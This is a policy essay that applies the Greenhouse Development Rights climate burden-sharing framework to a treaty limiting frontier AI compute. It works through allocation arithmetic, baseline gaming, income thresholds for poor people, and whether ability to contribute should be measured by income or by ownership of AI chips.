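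Suppose giving up a unit costs $1 billion anywhere, and C pays A $6 billion to give up 6 units in its place. A gives up 24 units in total and receives $6 billion, so its net cost is $18 billion. B's cost is $6 billion. C gives up 10 units and pays for 6, so its cost is $16 billion. These costs are 45, 15 and 40 percent of the total, the same as the index shares, so the division is fair by the framework's own standard.

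The money goes to a different kind of country than in the climate case. When Britain buys reductions in China, a richer country helps a poorer one to develop with less carbon. But C buys its reductions from A, so it pays the world's leading AI power to do less of the AI development that caused alarm.

The index also increases A's relative lead over B. A starts with 3.5 times as much compute as B, and a uniform cut would keep that ratio. The index allocates 52 units to A and 14 to B, which gives A 3.7 times as much. If C buys its six units from B instead of A, B drops to 8 and A has 6.5 times as much.

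### Why the leader gets off lightly

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let W be the world baseline, Q the required cut, s a country's share of the baseline and r its index share. The country starts with s × W units and has to give up r × Q. Dividing the second amount by the first gives:

percentage cut = (Q / W) × (r / s)

Q / W is the uniform cut, so each country's percentage cut is the uniform cut multiplied by the ratio of its index share to its share of baseline compute. For A, this is 40 percent × 45/70, or 25.7 percent. A country cuts by less than the uniform rate whenever its share of baseline compute is larger than its index share.

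Applied to carbon, the same rule requires disproportionately large cuts from the richest large emitter. The United States had 34.3 percent of the index in 2007 and 23.7 percent of emissions since 1990. If its share of baseline emissions was close to its share of past emissions, its required percentage cut would have been about 1.4 times the world average. Frontier compute is more concentrated than emissions or income, and Irwin and colleagues note that a few developed economies control most of the advanced chips. Shares based on income would spread the burden over many rich countries that have very little of the compute.

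An allocation turns negative when r / s exceeds W / Q. In the example, W / Q is 2.5 and C's r / s is 4, so C's allocation is negative. A stricter cap would push it further below zero. If the cap fell from 60 units to 20, the allocations would be 34 for A, 8 for B and −22 for C. A's allocation alone would exceed the global cap, and the cap would hold only if C paid for 22 units of cuts in A and B. Under a complete halt, C would have to pay for 30 units.

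There is a case for accepting this. If uncontrolled AI endangers people everywhere, C gains as much from the cap as A does, and C can afford to contribute. A would still make the largest absolute cut, 18 units before any trading, nearly twice C's original total. The percentage cut is a poor measure of sacrifice if the framework's purpose is to share costs by ability and responsibility. But Baer and colleagues justified payments to poorer countries by those countries' right to develop, and that argument doesn't apply to a payment to A.

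### Attempts to fix it

Using the index only for a safety fund would avoid the need to set a baseline or pay anyone for stopping. The fund could also draw on revenue from AI. Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on each unit of text or other data that a model processes for a customer. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, so countries without data centres would get revenue too. At a 10 percent rate, the tax would raise ten cents for each dollar customers spend on AI.

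A fund avoids the odd payments by leaving the hardest question alone. Somebody still has to decide which countries run the 60 permitted units.

Another idea is to give responsibility more weight, on the theory that the leader has done most to create the risk. Suppose A, B and C have 20, 10 and 70 percent of the world's capacity, and that their shares of responsibility match their baselines, at 70, 20 and 10 percent. Weighting capacity and responsibility equally gives the index shares used above, 45, 15 and 40 percent. If responsibility gets three quarters of the weight, A's index share rises to 57.5 percent and its cut rises to 33 percent. If responsibility gets all the weight, every country cuts by exactly 40 percent.

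So A would cut no more under an index that ignored ability to pay than under a uniform cut. It would have to cut by more than 40 percent only if its share of responsibility were larger than its share of the baseline, which could happen to an early leader whose rivals were catching up. If A had 90 percent of the responsibility, it would cut by 51 percent under that index.

A blunter solution is to refuse to pay countries for reducing a risk that they create. The parties could set any negative allocation to zero and divide the shortfall among the other countries in proportion to their index shares. A and B would absorb C's 6 units and end up with 47.5 and 12.5. C would no longer pay anybody, but it would still lose all its compute, while A's cut would rise only to 32 percent.

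Suppose the safeguard that Baer and colleagues proposed for carbon applied here, so that every country had to cut at home by at least the world average, 40 percent. That would leave A with 42 units, B with 12 and C with 6. A would have cut 28 units when its share was 18, and B would have cut 8 when its share was 6. The safeguard determines where the cuts happen but not who pays for them, so if the index still governs the costs, C would owe A and B for 12 units, twice as many as before.

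An auction would reverse the payments, so that the party creating the risk pays. Christoph's World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a total cap on compute for high-stakes training runs, with tradable permits. Developers with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same run, which partly answers the article's warning that "Compute is not harm". Revenue from selling the permits could fund auditing and evaluation in poorer countries. At $1 billion a unit, A would pay $42 billion to use 42 units instead of receiving money for the units it gave up. The index could still divide any further costs.

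An auction would still require someone to sell the permits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses a similar scheme from Plan A, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues. In that scenario, countries agree to cap their production of robots and compute, sell permits to the highest bidder and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. The market divides the capacity among companies, but the countries have to negotiate their caps first. If one world body sold all the permits instead, country A's companies might outbid everyone else.

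Domestic law may require some payments regardless of any international formula. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States government can seize private property such as AI chips for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. American taxpayers would then compensate American companies, but that wouldn't mean C should compensate A.

### What counts as a baseline?

All these calculations treat the baseline as known, but no one can observe it, because it describes a world without the agreement. Baer and colleagues expected plenty of "gaming" over climate baselines and hoped that international scrutiny would at least expose it. AI baselines leave more room for gaming, because a country's plans for data centres can double in a year.

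Suppose A claims it would have used 100 units instead of 70. The world baseline becomes 130 and the required cut 70. A's part of the cut rises by 13.5 units, but its baseline rises by 30, so its allocation rises from 52 to 68.5. B's allocation falls to 9.5 and C's to −18. In general, each extra unit a country adds to its baseline raises its allocation by one minus its index share. A country gains most from exaggerating if it has plausible plans to build and a small index share.

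The "no regrets" rule would also be difficult to apply. Its nearest equivalent for AI would leave out any slowdown a company would choose for its own reasons, such as delaying a release to fix a dangerous model or cancelling a training run expected to lose money. A negotiator could argue that Anthropic's recent training delay belongs in the American baseline and earns no credit, or that it is a sacrifice and should count.

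A percentage cut has no meaning for countries that have never trained a frontier model, because their frontier baseline is zero. Their allocation is minus their share of the required cut. A rich country in this position would have to pay, even though it has no frontier training to stop. It might reply that it had been about to build a large cluster, but few such claims would be believable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* observes that costs have already ruled out almost every organization except the largest technology companies, the AI companies partnered with them and their Chinese equivalents.

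Credits for staying below a baseline would increase the temptation. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) explains that pollution credit programmes set a baseline for each company but don't cap the total, so in theory they can issue unlimited credits. A country could earn credits under such a programme by promising not to build a supercomputer it never intended to build.

The same paper proposes capping the compute used to run models for consumers, but not the compute used to train them. Nearly every country would then have a baseline above zero, since people almost everywhere use AI. But many of them use models that run abroad, so negotiators would have to choose whether to count compute where the chips are or where the customers are, as they do with the carbon in exported goods. The paper is mainly about efficiency and energy use, and such a cap would do little to stop a company from training a more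 dangerous model.

If a poor country has a compute baseline of zero and an index share close to zero, it owes almost nothing, but its allocation is also zero. Under the climate formula, a poor country with a small index share can increase its emissions because its carbon baseline rises as its economy grows. A country with no frontier compute in its baseline has no such room to grow. Better methods might eventually help it, since Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, which would reduce it to a ninth after two years. But the treaty they propose would restrict the research behind those gains and ban runs above the threshold for everyone.

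## Does an income threshold protect the right to development when AI is limited?

The exemption for poor people rests on a right to development, which Baer and colleagues distinguish from a right to economic growth. They mean a right to "a modest but dignified level of well-being", at which people have met their basic needs and no longer live with the insecurity of poverty. Until people reach that level, they may spend all their money on getting there, and others have to pay for protecting the climate. The right belongs to individuals, not states, so the exemption covers poor Americans but not rich Indians.

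Baer and colleagues defend the income threshold mainly as a way to get poor countries to sign a climate agreement, although the threshold sounds like a moral appeal. That argument is much weaker for AI, because the few companies that train frontier models could stop without the consent of poor countries such as Malawi. Poor countries would gain some bargaining power if developers started moving data centres there to escape the limit. For now, the case for sparing poor people the costs of limiting AI has to be mostly moral.

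### Where the line comes from

The second edition of the framework, published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, takes its poverty line from the economist Lant Pritchett. Pritchett looked for the income at which people typically reach acceptable levels of the Millennium Development Goals, United Nations targets that included primary schooling for every child. He put it at about $16 a day at purchasing power parity, or roughly $6,000 a year. Baer and colleagues call the more familiar $1 a day a "destitution line" and point out that people living on well over $2 a day can still face malnutrition and high infant mortality.

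*The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* sets its income threshold above its $6,000 poverty line because escaping poverty isn't the same as living with dignity. The 2007 edition added half, which gave $9,000, and the 2008 edition added a quarter, which gave $7,500. Tax-free allowances, eligibility rules for social services and definitions of the "near-poor" often include a similar margin. The paper admits that the exact level is "somewhat arbitrary". Both editions claim that their figure draws the line "in just about the right place", though the two figures are $1,500 apart. Average world income in 2005 was between them, at about $8,500. The median was only about $3,500, so either threshold exempts well over half of the world's people.

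Income is a crude measure of how well someone lives, as Baer and colleagues concede. It leaves out health, physical security, political freedom and the strength of a community. They keep it because, in poor and middle-income countries, it closely tracks infant mortality, life expectancy, malnutrition and schooling. It also shows how much people can afford to pay, and roughly how much they consume and therefore how much carbon they emit. Income would still be a guide to hardship and ability to pay if the costs came from limiting AI, but it is no guide to how much frontier compute a person has used, because nearly everyone has used none.

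### Objections from climate ethics

The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf assigns the right to development primarily to states. The climate convention gives the right to promote sustainable development to its "Parties", which are governments, and Moellendorf (2020), in *Responsibility for Increasing Mitigation Ambition*, reads this as a state's freedom to pursue energy-intensive development programmes. This reading has some merit, since a villager can't build a power grid alone. Moellendorf would also judge a country's ability to pay by its level of human development, usually measured by the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, schooling and income.

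Baer and colleagues worry that a right held by states would let rich people "hide behind the poor" in their own country. They give the right to individuals instead, but acknowledge in a 2009 paper that a treaty among sovereign states offers "no obvious way to give legal meaning" to such a right. A government whose bill is small because most of its people are poor can still raise the money by taxing cooking fuel. The abstract of Baer's 2012 reflection on the framework, which Greenhouse Development Rights (2012) reproduces, accurately describes people below the threshold as "nominally exempted".

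Any threshold can also be criticized as arbitrary. Moellendorf made this criticism in an earlier paper, *Treaty Norms and Climate Change Mitigation* (2009), against a rival proposal that would require countries with an HDI of at least 0.800 to cut emissions and let all others increase theirs. It is hard to justify setting the threshold at 0.800 rather than 0.799. Brazil, at exactly 0.800, would have to cut its emissions, while St Lucia, at 0.795, would not, although St Lucia emitted more carbon dioxide per person (2.22 tonnes, against Brazil's 1.94).

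The objection is much weaker against the development threshold, because crossing it changes very little. At the flat rate of about 1.75 percent in the second edition's example, a person earning $7,501, which is $1 above the threshold, owes two cents. The choice of threshold still shifts a good deal of the burden between China and the United States. Moellendorf calls subtracting the threshold the framework's "chief virtue" because it lets poor countries develop even if the world has to cut emissions very deeply.

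The political theorist Simon Caney reaches a similar exemption from a different starting point. *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged* (Caney, 2010) begins with the principle that polluters should pay, but exempts emissions needed for survival and passes their cost to the wealthy. Caney adds that it would be a mistake to decide who bears the burden of climate change without considering what people are owed economically in general.

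Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, objects that Caney asks very little of poor people even for costs they created themselves, and does not separate emissions that are hard to avoid from those that are easy to avoid. The same objection applies to an income threshold, which exempts a person on $5,000 who wastes fuel as fully as one who burns it to cook. A defender could reply that no agency can inspect the fuel use of several billion people, and that the sums involved are small. The objection barely applies to frontier AI, because poor people have had almost no part in creating the risk.

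### Money and permission

In climate policy, the income threshold relieves people who are still poor of both the "costs and constraints" of the climate crisis, according to a summary by Jeffrey Sachs and Shiv Someshwar of Columbia University in Greenhouse Development Rights' *Sachs and Someshwar* (2012). These people owe no money, and they may use the energy they need to stop being poor.

Permission to use energy matters a great deal for development. Moellendorf recounts that between 1990 and 2015, China's HDI rose from 0.499 to 0.738, while its electricity use per person grew eightfold and its carbon dioxide emissions per person more than tripled. Thailand followed a similar course. *Treaty Norms and Climate Change Mitigation* cites a United Nations estimate that bringing electricity to rural Bangladesh raises incomes by 11 percent and prevents 25 child deaths for every 1,000 households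 connected. A climate treaty that held back electricity would lead to deaths, however it divided the costs.

However, the framework does not let poor countries burn coal indefinitely. In the second edition's figures for 2020, China would fund cuts of about 380 million tonnes of carbon itself, and other countries would fund cuts of another 350 million tonnes inside China. The threshold secures something closer to clean electricity at someone else's expense for a poor household than a licence to pollute. This works because electricity from a wind turbine is as useful to the household as electricity from a coal plant.

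The exemption from payment can be applied to AI without much trouble. Suppose governments divide the cost of a hypothetical $10 billion safety fund by the framework's projected shares for 2010. The United States would pay $3.3 billion. The least developed countries, with 11.7 percent of the world's people, would pay about $10 million between them, and their better-off citizens would account for all of it.

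Other ways of raising the money could undo the exemption. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would fall on the use of AI. If the AI company passed on a 10 percent tax in full, a student in Lagos who spends $5 a month on a chatbot would pay another 50 cents, whatever the student's family earned. A company could instead absorb the tax and save money by shrinking its free service, which poor people are the most likely to rely on. Governments could refund the tax in poor countries or exempt those countries from it. But exempting everyone in a country would also exempt its rich users, which Baer and colleagues designed the threshold to prevent.

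As a permission, the income threshold has almost no effect on frontier AI, because nobody earning less than $7,500 a year trains a frontier model. "Survival compute" at the frontier, the counterpart of survival emissions, is therefore zero, and excluding it from the calculation changes no one's allocation.

A very low limit on training could affect smaller developers. Under Miotti's draft treaty, whose safety rules start at 10^21 FLOP, a university in Ghana that trained a modest model for a local language could have to pay for outside audits. An exemption would help, but an income threshold is a poor way to grant it, because the threshold applies to people rather than institutions, and the university's researchers may well earn more than $7,500.

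### What a limit could cost poor people

A limit on AI could do more harm by delaying or preventing the benefits AI might bring, such as new drugs, tutoring, better crops and economic growth. Even people who owe nothing to the safety fund would bear this loss. Moellendorf's version of the right accounts for it better than an income threshold does, because it protects states against policies that slow development. But Moellendorf objects only to sacrificing development unnecessarily, and a limit that prevented a catastrophe would hardly be unnecessary. *Treaty Norms and Climate Change Mitigation* makes the equivalent point about warming, where a looser limit would demand less of rich countries but set back development through floods, hunger and disease.

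For many poor people, the main obstacle to using AI is lack of internet access rather than the state of the frontier. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated in *Facts and Figures 2025* that 94 percent of people in high-income countries used the internet, against 23 percent in low-income ones. The remaining 77 percent can't use any chatbot, but they could still benefit from a vaccine or seed variety that someone else developed with AI.

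Where people have access to AI, the gains can be substantial. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025), a World Bank paper, describes a trial in Nigeria in which secondary-school students spent six weeks learning English with Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot that used GPT-4. On a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, they scored 0.31 standard deviations above students who had not taken part. The gain in English alone was 0.23, which is still large for six weeks. The students had computers, an internet connection and teachers to guide them, so the result shows what AI can do in schools that have all three.

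The evidence from medicine is more mixed. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) examined nearly 40,000 patient visits at Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had an OpenAI model checking their decisions made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards. OpenAI took part in the study and had an interest in the result.

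Both studies used models that were already behind the frontier by the end of 2025. A halt to new frontier training would therefore leave these benefits in place, since the tutor and the medical assistant could keep running. The reallocation from research to serving customers that Larsen and Dean suggest might even make them cheaper. Poor people would lose the improvements that later tools would have brought.

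A ceiling on the size of existing models would be much harsher. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about twenty times Miotti's limit, so a strict ban would take away the model that the Nigerian students used. If compute needs keep falling threefold a year, developers might be able to replace it with an equally good model trained under the ceiling about three years after the original, unless the treaty also restricted research into better methods.

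Lost growth is harder to estimate, but a rough calculation can compare it with the money the threshold saves. If a flat tax with no threshold paid for a safety fund costing 0.01 percent of gross world product, a person earning $2,000 a year would pay 20 cents a year. If AI would raise that person's income by 1 percent, the lowest estimate for world GDP that Irwin and colleagues cite, a one-year delay would cost them $20, a hundred times what the exemption saves. At the highest estimate, 45 percent, the delay would cost $900.

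The calculation assumes that poor people would receive a proportional share of the gains, which is doubtful. AI might give a farmer better advice but put a call-centre worker out of work, in which case a delay would hurt the farmer and help the call-centre worker. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from preventing disaster. Still, exempting poor people from a small levy protects only a small part of what they have at stake, unless AI turns out to have almost no effect on their incomes.

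### Other places to draw the line

The simplest fix is to update the income line for inflation. At an assumed rate of 2.5 percent a year, $7,500 in 2005 prices would be about $12,600 in 2026. Governments could instead repeat Pritchett's search for the income at which children finish school and seldom die young. The two methods could give quite different answers. If AI made good teaching and diagnosis very cheap, people would need less money to reach the same standard of living, and the second method would give a lower line. Either line would protect only poor people's money. Governments could abuse either one by understating incomes, especially where few people have formal jobs and surveys are old.

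A threshold based on access to AI would target the benefits of AI directly. A country might owe nothing until half of its adults could use a competent AI model at an affordable price. This would cover people who earn slightly more than the income threshold but live without a reliable internet connection. It would also bring back the abrupt cutoff that Moellendorf criticized, since a country at 49 percent would be exempt and one at 51 percent would not.

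A test based on access to AI also creates a bad incentive, because a government could stay exempt by blocking foreign chatbots, and its citizens would lose the access that the rule was meant to protect. A test based on adoption would exempt a rich country whose people disliked AI. Requiring a low average income as well would exclude that country, but a poor country could still block chatbots to stay exempt. High adoption also doesn't prove that people are better off, as the case of Penda's patients suggests.

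A floor for national computing capacity would come closest to Moellendorf's idea of a right held by states. Whatever the global cap, each country could build and keep a minimum amount of compute, enough to run models for its own hospitals and schools and to train small ones in its own languages. Poor countries would have room to grow, which they would not have under a baseline of zero. They would also have some protection if a foreign company raised its prices or withdrew its service.

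But a poor country may not have the money to build a data centre, so it might never use its floor. It could instead lease the floor to a foreign company, much as some countries register foreign ships. Suppose the world caps compute at 60 units, as in the three-country example, and adds a floor of 2 units for each of 30 poor countries. Together, those countries could hold another 60 units, doubling the total. A frontier company that leased all of their floors would gain 60 units of compute outside the cap. The parties could prevent this by counting the floor inside the cap, by banning foreign leases, or by letting countries use the floor only to run approved models. Each rule would need inspectors, and the last would prevent the university in Ghana from training its own model.

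A national compute floor also doesn't ensure that poor people benefit. The government could use the chips for surveillance, or a few well-connected firms could take them all. Baer and colleagues assigned the right to development to individuals so that elites couldn't claim what is due to the poor. A national floor would again let them do so.

When a poor household needs electricity, the framework has richer people pay for a cleaner substitute. None of these thresholds does the same for AI. The equivalent would be a duty to fund connections, computers and the use of permitted models in poor countries for as long as the limit lasts. Where no AI model would help, the money could pay for nurses and teachers. This duty would protect more of what poor people stand to lose than any exemption could. It would also be expensive, and much of the money spent on models would go to the companies whose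 work the treaty limits.

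## Should ability to contribute be measured by income or by command of AI resources?

A limit on AI would require money for inspectors and safety research, and providing poor countries with internet connections and permitted AI models would add to the cost. Under the index, people with high incomes would pay most of this, wherever they live. Income is a good measure of ability to pay, but a limit also needs companies that will stop training runs and specialists who can check that they have stopped. Average income doesn't reliably indicate which countries have those companies and specialists.

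### The case for charging the rich

In the 1999 article *Global environment and international inequality*, the philosopher Henry Shue set out the principle of ability to pay, which holds that when several parties are all bound to contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. In one example, three parties have 90, 30 and 9 units of income, each worth $100 a year, and someone proposes that they all give up a third. The richest would pay $3,000 and keep $6,000. The equal rate seems unfair because the poorest, who would pay only $300, would have $600 left to live on in a place where survival costs $750.

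Shue reaches the same conclusion about the atmosphere from two other principles, that people should clean up their own mess and that everyone should have a guaranteed minimum. Rich countries had emitted most of the greenhouse gases, so it hardly mattered which principle a negotiator preferred. The choice matters much more for AI, because many rich countries have never trained a frontier model. Shue's ability-to-pay principle also applies only to parties that are bound to contribute, and a government that sees no danger in frontier AI can deny that it has any such obligation.

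Caney applies ability to pay to costs that polluters can't or shouldn't cover, such as those from the emissions of earlier generations. An obvious objection is that the rich would be paying for something that isn't their fault. Caney replies that if the rich refuse, either the poor will pay or the victims of warming will suffer, and they are no more to blame. Caney adds that if someone sitting next to us falls seriously ill, a person well placed to help ought to do so, even without having caused the illness. That is a reasonable answer to a rich country that objects to contributing because it has no AI industry. But the example also shows the limits of income as a measure, since the person best placed to help may be a doctor of modest means.

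### Rich people in poor countries

The framework is distinctive in applying ability to pay to individuals. In their 2009 paper, Baer and colleagues aimed to treat people of equal wealth similarly in every country. Their 2007 report illustrates why with Mukesh Ambani, then the 14th richest person in the world, who was building a 60-storey home in Mumbai at an estimated cost of half a billion dollars. Baer and colleagues thought it absurd to ignore such a fortune just because most Indians are poor. In 2005, more than 40 million Indians had incomes above $9,000, which is more than the population of Canada.

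The formula doesn't capture incomes as large as Ambani's, though. On the log-normal curve for India, the richest of 1.09 billion people would earn about $148,000 a year. Because the average is fixed, the curve assigns the rest of the billionaires' income to people lower down, many of them below the threshold, where it doesn't count toward capacity. India's capacity therefore comes out too low. Tax records or lists of large fortunes could correct this, but they would make the index more complicated.

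AI chips would be a worse measure of a country's ability to contribute than income. Suppose a foreign company puts 1 percent of the world's AI chips in a data centre in Fairland, the imaginary country where everyone earns $5,000. Under a measure based on chips, Fairland would have to contribute, although nobody there reaches the income threshold. Unfairland has the same average income and 20,000 rich people, but it would owe nothing because it has no chips.

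### Paying, stopping and checking

Climate policy has long distinguished between the ability to pay for emissions cuts and the ability to make them. The Pew Center on Global Climate Change (1998) suggested judging countries by their responsibility for emissions, their standard of living and their opportunity to reduce emissions. For example, a poor country with old, inefficient power plants has plenty of opportunity to reduce emissions but little money to do it.

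With AI, the opportunity to stop belongs mostly to the United States and China, but a few other countries can make someone else stop. South Korea has no publicly identified major AI cluster, but it makes much of the world's advanced memory, which AI chips need. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research group that tracks computing power, puts the Chinese chipmaker Huawei's 2026 output of AI compute at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Without foreign memory, that share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. South Korea's power to withhold memory has little to do with its national income and doesn't appear in a count of installed chips.

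Checking compliance with limits on AI requires people who can test frontier models and inspect data centres. Nobody seems to have counted these people by country. The nearest substitute is a count of researchers, and TIME reports that China produces far more top AI researchers than the United States. But some of them work abroad, and researchers who can build a better model can't necessarily tell whether it is safe.

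Charging countries for having such people would also be unwise, because a government would owe more if it trained a hundred evaluators than if it trained none. Shue is right that fairness and incentives are separate matters, which is his answer to the usual complaint that progressive rates discourage effort. But a safety fund exists partly to produce more evaluators, so it shouldn't penalize the countries that already train them.

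### Who has the chips?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, from customs records and domestic production, that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that the European Union had less than 5 percent of high-performance AI compute in 2025. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. In May 2025, Epoch AI described the roles of Germany, Japan and France as marginal.

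Companies that train leading models are about as concentrated. Irwin and colleagues name four in the United States and two in China, and put Mistral of France and G42 of the United Arab Emirates in a second tier. In a chart that Poleg compiled in 2026 from Epoch AI's database, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models.

The table compares these figures with the capacity shares in the 2007 index. Japan's share comes from putting its 2005 data into the formula.

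| | Share of world capacity, 2005 | Share of AI compute | Leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.8% | 72% | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI |
| China | 7.1% | about 10% | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| European Union | 29.0% | under 5% | Mistral (second tier) |
| Japan | about 9% | marginal | none listed |

The capacity figures are two decades old, and China's share has probably grown a great deal since. But the gap between Europe's share of income and its share of compute is far too large for newer data to close.

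The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the figures for China's AI clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little. Measuring the power supply of data centres gives China a similar share, around 11 percent according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Inspectors may find power supply easier to check than the number of chips, but it would overstate the compute of a country with inefficient chips.

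*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can rent many supercomputers remotely, so any count of chips also needs a rule for assigning them to countries. A data centre in Abu Dhabi might belong to an American cloud company and train a model for a French one. Depending on the rule, its chips could count for any of the three countries.

### Where the measures disagree

Japan and the European Union together had 38 percent of the world's capacity in 2005, more than the United States. They would therefore pay more than the United States to limit an industry they barely have if shares were based on income. Shares based on chips would have them pay very little, although their citizens would benefit from the protection as much as anyone. Income seems the fairer measure for a safety fund, because lacking a frontier laboratory is no reason for a rich country to pay less, but it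 is much less useful for deciding who must stop training.

The Gulf states have money and, increasingly, chips. Phillips-Robins and two colleagues estimate that a data centre takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the United Arab Emirates, against 24 in the United States, though the war in Iran may slow projects down. But much of the Gulf's wealth belongs to governments, while the index spreads oil revenue along the income curve as if residents, including migrant labourers, received it. A Gulf government can clearly afford to contribute, but the number of residents above the threshold is a poor measure of how much.

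India has a large technology elite, a low average income and few leading developers. The income measure at least requires some of that elite to contribute. A measure based on chips would exempt them now and could give India a fast-growing obligation later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank India fifth among ten countries as a place to build a data centre, and calculate that it would rise to second if it finished projects a year sooner. If foreign companies then built there, India's measured ability would rise sharply, while most of the income might go abroad.

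China can afford more advanced chips than it can legally buy, because American export controls restrict its purchases. Epoch AI found that by early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as China's main source of AI computing power. One of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. A measure based on chips would reduce China's bill because of American policy, and the United States would have to make up the difference.

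Smuggling makes a country's AI resources harder to measure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China would be unlikely to declare those chips if doing so increased its required contribution, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its estimates of who owns the world's compute.

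### What PPP income can buy

Adjusting for purchasing power parity (PPP) raises measured Indian incomes because rent, food and haircuts cost less in India than in the United States. The adjustment is right for deciding who is poor but wrong for deciding how many chips a country can import, because Nvidia's chips don't cost less in India. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that computing equipment costs about the same everywhere and makes up most of the cost of building a data centre.

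The 2007 report allows a rough estimate of the difference between income at market exchange rates and at PPP. It uses the World Bank's income categories, which are based on market exchange rates. China was a lower-middle-income country, so its average income was at most $3,465 at market rates. Its PPP income was $6,920, about twice that limit. India was a low-income country, with an average of at most $875 at market rates and $3,452 at PPP, nearly four times the limit. The World Bank's later price data would shrink both ratios, but the problem would remain.

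To buy $1 billion of imported chips, India would have had to give up nearly $4 billion of goods and services at PPP. China's capacity of $2.2 trillion would have been worth at most about $1.1 trillion to a foreign supplier. It would make sense for an AI fund to use PPP for the development threshold and market rates for income above it, at least for the hardware part of its budget. Inspectors' wages are different because a Chinese inspector working in China spends most of their salary at Chinese prices.

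At market exchange rates, a country's measured capacity would fall by a fifth if its currency lost a fifth of its value against the dollar, even if its people were no poorer. Averaging over several years would reduce this effect.

Even at the right exchange rate, money may not buy compute. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, concluded in May that chip production had begun to limit the AI buildout, because new factories take years to build. A rich country that decided to equip its own testing centre would have to wait for chips.

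### What companies own

The largest holders of AI resources are companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or roughly 2 percent of the country's gross domestic product, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

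The index counts some of this wealth but assigns it to the wrong people. The profits that companies keep raise the national average income, and the formula spreads them over the whole population. On the American income curve for 2005, the richest person earns only about $4.5 million a year. A founder's shares could gain $10 billion in value without raising the country's capacity, because the index counts income, which doesn't include rising share prices.

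Multinational companies can also move their profits. Irwin and colleagues explain that they avoid tax by transferring ownership of digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. If an AI company books $5 billion of profit in a rich country of five million people, that country's average income rises by $1,000. Nearly all of the increase counts as capacity, although residents may never receive the money.

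Foreign shareholders also make it harder to assign income to a country. Suppose a laboratory in California makes $10 billion and is owned 60 percent by Americans, 25 percent by Europeans and 15 percent by a Gulf state's investment fund. Under gross domestic product, the whole $10 billion counts as income in the United States. A count by ownership would assign $2.5 billion to Europe and $1.5 billion to the Gulf state, where the money would belong to no individual.

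A simpler approach is to charge the companies. Caney argues that the duty to pay falls on anything that can possess wealth, including corporations, and Bourban, in *Mitigation Duties*, examines the case for assigning duties to "carbon majors", the big fossil-fuel producers. If owners of AI chips paid for a hypothetical $10 billion safety fund in proportion to their compute, the five cloud companies would owe $7.1 billion. That is about 1 percent of what America's biggest technology companies are spending on clusters this year, and more than twice the $3.3 billion the entire United States would owe under the index's projected shares for 2010.

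The company that owns the chips often rents them to the one training the model, and it could pass the charge on by raising the rent. The treaty would also have to deduct what companies paid from their home countries' bills. Otherwise an American shareholder would pay once through the company and again as a taxpayer. Governments would then argue over which country should get the deduction, and the Gulf fund would claim part of it.

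### Counting the same chips twice

Another objection to including chips in the measure of capacity is that the same hardware would increase a country's share of the burden twice if past compute is also used to measure its responsibility for AI risk.

In the three-country example, Country A has 20 percent of the world's capacity, 70 percent of the responsibility and 70 percent of the compute. Its index share was 45 percent, the average of its capacity and responsibility shares. If chips supply half of the capacity measure, A's capacity share rises to 45 percent, halfway between 20 and 70, and its index share rises to 57.5 percent. Giving responsibility three quarters of the weight produced the same index share, so adding chips to capacity changes the weights in effect without an open decision to change them.

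Measures of capacity and responsibility can reasonably overlap. A rich person who breaks a window has two reasons to pay for it: they caused the damage and they can afford the repair. The original climate index also has heavy overlap, because its measure of responsibility depends so much on capacity. A country's chips and its past training are also not quite the same thing. A government may have bought its first cluster last month and trained nothing yet, while a laboratory that has always rented chips may have trained models for years without owning any.

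For AI, capacity and responsibility are unusually hard to separate if capacity is measured by present compute and responsibility by past compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the performance of the leading machines has doubled every nine months. If all compute grew at that pace, all past use would equal only about 13 months of use at today's rate, and half of it would date from the last nine months. A country's share of past compute would then be close to its share of present compute, unless that share had recently changed a lot. Carbon emissions grow far more slowly, so past and present shares can differ for decades.

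Adding chips to a measure based on income also counts part of their value twice, because the revenue they bring in already contributes to national income. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity.

Moellendorf prefers to judge countries by human development alone, partly because complicated formulas give diplomats more to dispute. Human development would be a poor guide to AI resources, but the argument for a simple formula is a good one. Payments could be based on income, measured at market exchange rates when the money is spent on hardware. Command of AI resources could be left out of the payment formula and used to determine who has to stop training, open data centres to inspectors and lend out staff.

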